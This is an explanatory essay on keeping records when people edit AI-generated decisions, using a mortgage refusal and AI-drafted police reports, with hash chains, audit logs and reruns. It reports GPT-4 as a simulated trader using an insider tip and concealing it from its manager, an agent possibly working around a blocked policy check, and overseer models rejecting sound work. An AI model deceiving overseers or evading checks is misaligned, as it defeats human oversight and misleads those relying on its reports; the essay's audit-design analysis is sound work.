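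The EU's AI Act classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For an override, a complete answer would include what the model recommended and why the underwriter departed from it. Article 14 requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, but it does not specify which reason they should record when they do. Most of the Act's rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the high-risk requirements, including those on oversight, to December 2027 for systems of this kind.

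Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, also combined the two. A company that used a high-risk AI system in a decision to refuse a loan would have had to give the principal reasons and disclose how, and to what degree, the system contributed. A lender that replaced a model's neighbourhood reason with "collateral" would therefore have had to account for both the reason code and the model's part in the refusal. Colorado has since amended the law, and the new version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

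## What must be kept for an edited decision to be reconstructed?

A lender can show that an edited notice is accurate only if it kept other records besides the notice. Some US police departments already face this problem because their officers edit AI-drafted reports.

One such system, Axon's Draft One, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer fills in bracketed gaps, corrects mistakes, signs a statement that they have reviewed the text, and pastes it into the department's records system. A 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, found that Draft One saved neither its original draft nor any later version, so the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

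Suppose the final report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture. Draft One processes only sound, so the officer may have added the gesture from memory, or the model may have inferred it from what people said. Nobody could tell from the department's files which had happened.

Axon designed Draft One not to save drafts. One of its product managers told a panel that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers. Another Axon employee argued that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors. EFF's argument seems better, since a reader of a typed report at least knows whose account it is.

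### California's first-draft rule

California responded with SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires a police agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must also record who used the AI and which footage it processed. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm that the facts are true.

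A defence lawyer who obtains both texts can now see what changed, but the law does not require a record of who made each change or why. Draft wording in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for state legislators, would have required the name of anyone who changed a report, but the enacted law omits this requirement. If a supervisor rewrote a sentence before the officer signed, a reader would probably attribute the change to the officer.

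Axon has since added a way to keep first drafts. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the function is off by default, so a California department has to switch it on. It saves only the first draft, not the later edits.

Even the first version can mislead, because a sentence in the "AI" draft may have come from the officer. Officers can type or dictate details before Draft One writes anything, and the model works those details into its draft. The software logs that an officer supplied details but does not keep them.

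Departments can also lose the draft while they still have the report. An optional setting deletes drafts along with the camera footage, and Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than footage. A lender could make the same mistake by keeping its notices for years but its model logs for only weeks.

### Recording the edit itself

The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, a draft standard that Shahid and colleagues published in June 2026, records each edit in an entry that identifies the original and contains the exact difference, the result, the reviewer's name and rationale, and the time. In the mortgage example, the entry would show who changed "low neighbourhood income" to "collateral" and the explanation they gave.

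The entry can also include an "intent_preserved" flag. The reviewer sets it to true if the edit expresses the same decision better, and to false if it substitutes a different one. The flag is part of the reviewer's own message, and the protocol does not check it or define precisely what counts as the same decision.

Two examples from Shahid and colleagues show how uncertain the answer can be. In one, a reviewer makes a reply to a customer warmer and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit. The flag is true, although requesting a credit looks like a new decision. In the other, a programmer downgrades an AI code reviewer's warning to a note because they consider it a false alarm, and the flag is again true.

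An overseer who changes the reason to "collateral" could honestly set the flag to true, because the lender still refuses the loan. The lender's statistics would then be wrong too. Shahid and colleagues suggest that a high number of "true" edits means an agent decides well but expresses itself badly. A lender that counted replaced reasons as "true" edits would work on its model's wording while the model kept refusing people because of their neighbourhood.

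Separate flags for changes to the decision and changes to the reason would help. Software could set the first by comparing the decisions in the two versions. The second needs judgement, and the overseer making that judgement might want to hide a reason. Someone else should therefore recheck a sample of edits, which is possible because the protocol preserves the difference between the versions.

### Protecting the record from later changes

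A lender facing a complaint might be tempted to rewrite its log. One protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. With H as the hash function, each entry's fingerprint is:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. To correct a mistake, the lender leaves the old entry in place and adds a new one. The protocol from Shahid and colleagues handles rollbacks the same way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also proposes a tamper-evident record for every decision an AI agent makes.

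A lender that controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints. An outsider could catch this only if they held an earlier fingerprint or checked signatures that the lender cannot forge. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades protection in four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and digitally signed.

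They treat protection as one of five conditions for an audit whose verdict would withstand a challenge. The last column shows how each condition applies to the mortgage example.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the lender must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The raw output and the edit |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed checks, retries and approvals |
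| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every fact that a rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The model version, the overseer and the author of any replacement rule |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Hashes or signatures |

Lenders could easily neglect the second condition. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent rewrote it and that a person gave approval. An auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it. Regeneration creates the same gap if a lender saves only the answer that passed.

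Nian and colleagues also prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was followed, however many other events it contains. Suppose a lender lets overseers change the reason for a refusal only after reassessing the application. If the lender's log has no field for reassessments, an entry reading "denied, collateral" could be compliant or a violation.

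None of this makes an entry true. If an overseer enters a false reason, a hash chain will preserve the false reason.

### Why the model's original answer is weak evidence

Keeping the original output proves that the overseer changed "low neighbourhood income", but the lender's only evidence that the neighbourhood was the reason is still the model's own explanation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, ranks this kind of evidence lowest, followed in ascending order by internal logs, rerunning or stress-testing the agent, inspecting the model's internals, and outside confirmation such as a broker's statement.

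One reason for the low ranking is an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4, acting as a trader, an insider tip. In most runs it used the tip, and it usually concealed this in its reports to the manager. An auditor who relied on those reports would have accepted a false account.

Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between the order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded more than three of these. Their coding is provisional, partly because they could read some studies only in summary.

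The ranking needs some adjustment for credit decisions. An independent appraisal is strong evidence of what a house is worth, but it doesn't show whether that value affected the refusal. Rerunning the model is more useful for finding that out. The original reason still matters because it gives an investigator a factor to test first.

### Running the decision again with one factor changed

To rerun a refusal, the lender needs the exact application, any documents or memory the model drew on, the full prompt, the model version and the settings that control randomness. The lender should leave the old answer out of the prompt, since models tend to generate justifications for any answer included there. It first reruns the application unchanged to see whether the refusal recurs, then changes one factor and runs it again.

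*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) builds this check into a system that sorts money-laundering alerts. For example, the system might remove a customer's link to a high-risk account, then check whether the recommendation changes as expected and whether the explanation stops citing the link. On synthetic alerts, the system scored 0.98 for citation validity but only 0.76 on the test with changed facts. Evidently, an explanation can cite real evidence that had little to do with the recommendation.

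Suppose the mortgage lender runs three versions of the invented application 20 times each. The model refuses the unchanged application 18 times. With the neighbourhood's income raised to the city median, it refuses five times. With the loan-to-value ratio cut from 90% to 70%, it refuses 18 times. The neighbourhood's effect on the refusal rate is:

Effect = 18/20 − 5/20 = 0.65

Standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.12

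The true effect is therefore probably between about 0.4 and 0.9. The estimated effect of the loan-to-value ratio is zero, though 20 runs cannot rule out an effect of up to about 0.2. If the true refusal rates were 90% and 25%, a lender that ran each version only once would see a refusal turn into an approval 67.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.75) and would miss the effect about a third of the time.

The method has several weak points:

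- **Unstable answers.** Ren and colleagues report an experiment that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate.
- **Missing models.** A lender can store its own copy of an eight-billion-parameter model in about 16 gigabytes. If it rents a model over the internet, the vendor may update or withdraw that version.
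- **Overlapping reasons.** If the debt ratio alone is enough for a refusal, changing the neighbourhood will make no difference, as in one version of Applicant A's case.
- **Human decisions.** Nobody can rerun an underwriter who now knows that the file is in dispute. The lender has to rely on notes from the time.

### What the overseer saw

When the overseer is a second model, the lender can rerun it too, but the result may depend on what else the model was shown. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a September study that tested this with five overseeing models and 19 restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one, and when it broke one, the reviews always included the evidence. The researchers varied whether the reviews were labelled with their restaurants' names and what account of checking came with the recommendation.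 The accounts ranged from none at all to a step-by-step one that included a claim to have re-examined one requirement and found it met. That claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the account claimed. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60% when the reviews had no labels. The increase was largest in three open-weight models:

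| Overseer | Good work rejected, no account | Most elaborate account | Most elaborate account, reviews labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The last column shows the results when each review was labeled with its restaurant's name. Without labels, about 60% of the mistaken rejections cited difficulty matching reviews to restaurants. Labels eliminated that complaint, but these three models still rejected more good work as the accounts grew longer. Without labels, two Claude Opus models changed much less, with their rejection rates for good work rising from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

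Chen and colleagues suggest that a detailed account gives a suspicious overseer more claims to doubt. At a lender, an overseer could reject and replace an accurate reason because the model described its checks at length. Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence scores would not have exposed its wrongful rejections of good work, because they were almost as high as those for its correct acceptances.

The lender should therefore store exactly what the overseer received, including labels and any reasoning trace. It can keep the full trace for auditors while showing the overseer a shorter version. The study does not establish that shorter versions are always safer. The errors it tested were never hidden, and a detailed trace might help an overseer find a subtler error.

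### A sample record

The invented refusal could produce the following record. Each entry would also contain the hash of the previous one.

| Entry | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Application, 3 March, 10:02 | Income $72,000; loan $270,000; house $300,000; debt ratio 40%; neighbourhood income 65% of city median; minority share 58% | Lending software |
| 2. Raw output, 10:02 | "Deny. Low neighbourhood income." Model version 4.1, prompt version 12, saved settings | Model |
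| 3. Check, 10:03 | Failed: reason absent from list version 7 | Validator |
| 4. Edit, 10:05 | Reason changed to "collateral". Decision changed: no. Ground changed: yes. New credit assessment: none. Rationale: "closest code on the list". Material seen: entries 2 and 3 only | Overseer J. Ortiz |
| 5. Rerun, 11:30 | Refusals out of 20: unchanged 18; neighbourhood income at city median 5; loan-to-value ratio 70%, 18 | Audit software |
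| 6. Correction, 4 March, 09:15 | "Collateral" withdrawn before notice sent. New decision ordered without neighbourhood data | Compliance officer |

Entry 4 matters most because it shows that the overseer saw neither the application nor an appraisal. If an underwriter had refused the loan because of a low appraisal, the entry would cite the appraisal and record a new assessment, but the first output and the final reason would be the same as they are here. A lender that saved only those two texts, as California requires of its police, could not tell the two cases apart.

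The rerun takes more work to produce than any other entry, but a lender does not need to do one for every file. It could rerun every case in which an overseer changed the ground for the decision without a new assessment, and a random sample of the rest.

### How long to keep the record, and at what cost

The EU's AI Act will require some of this. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of Articles 12 and 19, a high-risk system must log events automatically throughout its lifetime, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires. The EU has moved to postpone the high-risk requirements for credit scoring, including these duties.

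Ren and colleagues point out that the Act does not settle whether companies must keep prompts, retrieved documents and reasoning as records. A lender might therefore log an edit without keeping the reason that the edit removed. Six months may also be too short, because US lenders generally keep application files for 25 months, and a notice is hard to verify once the raw output behind it is gone.

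A stricter rule on changes requires US broker-dealers to store electronic records in a form nobody can overwrite, or to keep an audit trail from which they can recreate an altered or deleted original. The rule applies to the firm's official books and may not cover a model's internal logs, but it would suit edited credit decisions well.

Storage is cheap. At 20 kilobytes per record, a million applications would take up 20 gigabytes. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions in advance and writing tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. Staff time costs more. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, a police officers' association objected to the cost of labour, training and storage. It also objected to having to keep every draft, although the law covers only the first. The bill's sponsor replied that Draft One already had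 everything the bill required, but it could not yet keep first drafts. Axon had scheduled that function for December 2025, five months after the hearing.

Privacy is a harder problem. A complete credit record contains income, debts and perhaps a reasoning trace with guesses about the applicant. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not reconciled a permanent log with the EU's right to erasure. They suggest keeping sensitive material in separate encrypted storage and putting only its hash in the log. The lender could then delete the material without breaking the chain, but it could no longer rerun the decision, so it should keep the material until the time for complaints and legal claims has passed.

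The police association also feared that defence lawyers would use the disclosure of AI use to attack honest reports, and that clerical errors in keeping drafts would look like misconduct. Both could happen, but a first draft can also clear an officer by showing that the model wrote a false sentence. Saved drafts, which Axon called a disclosure headache, may be the only way for a defendant or a refused applicant to discover that someone changed the account. The lender's wish to avoid awkward evidence is a poor reason to destroy it, though it may justify limits on who can read the file.

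Overseers may also start making edits and writing rationales just to meet the record-keeping requirements. Draft One lets departments require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft, and Axon counts moving words as a change. An officer in a hurry could rearrange a few sentences and meet the target without checking any facts. Overseers can take similar shortcuts when a rationale is required. An overseer who knows that auditors search for "closest code on the list" can write "property risk reviewed" instead. A lender can make such shortcuts harder by requiring the overseer to attach the document they reviewed, and by having someone else compare a sample of rationales with the results of reruns.
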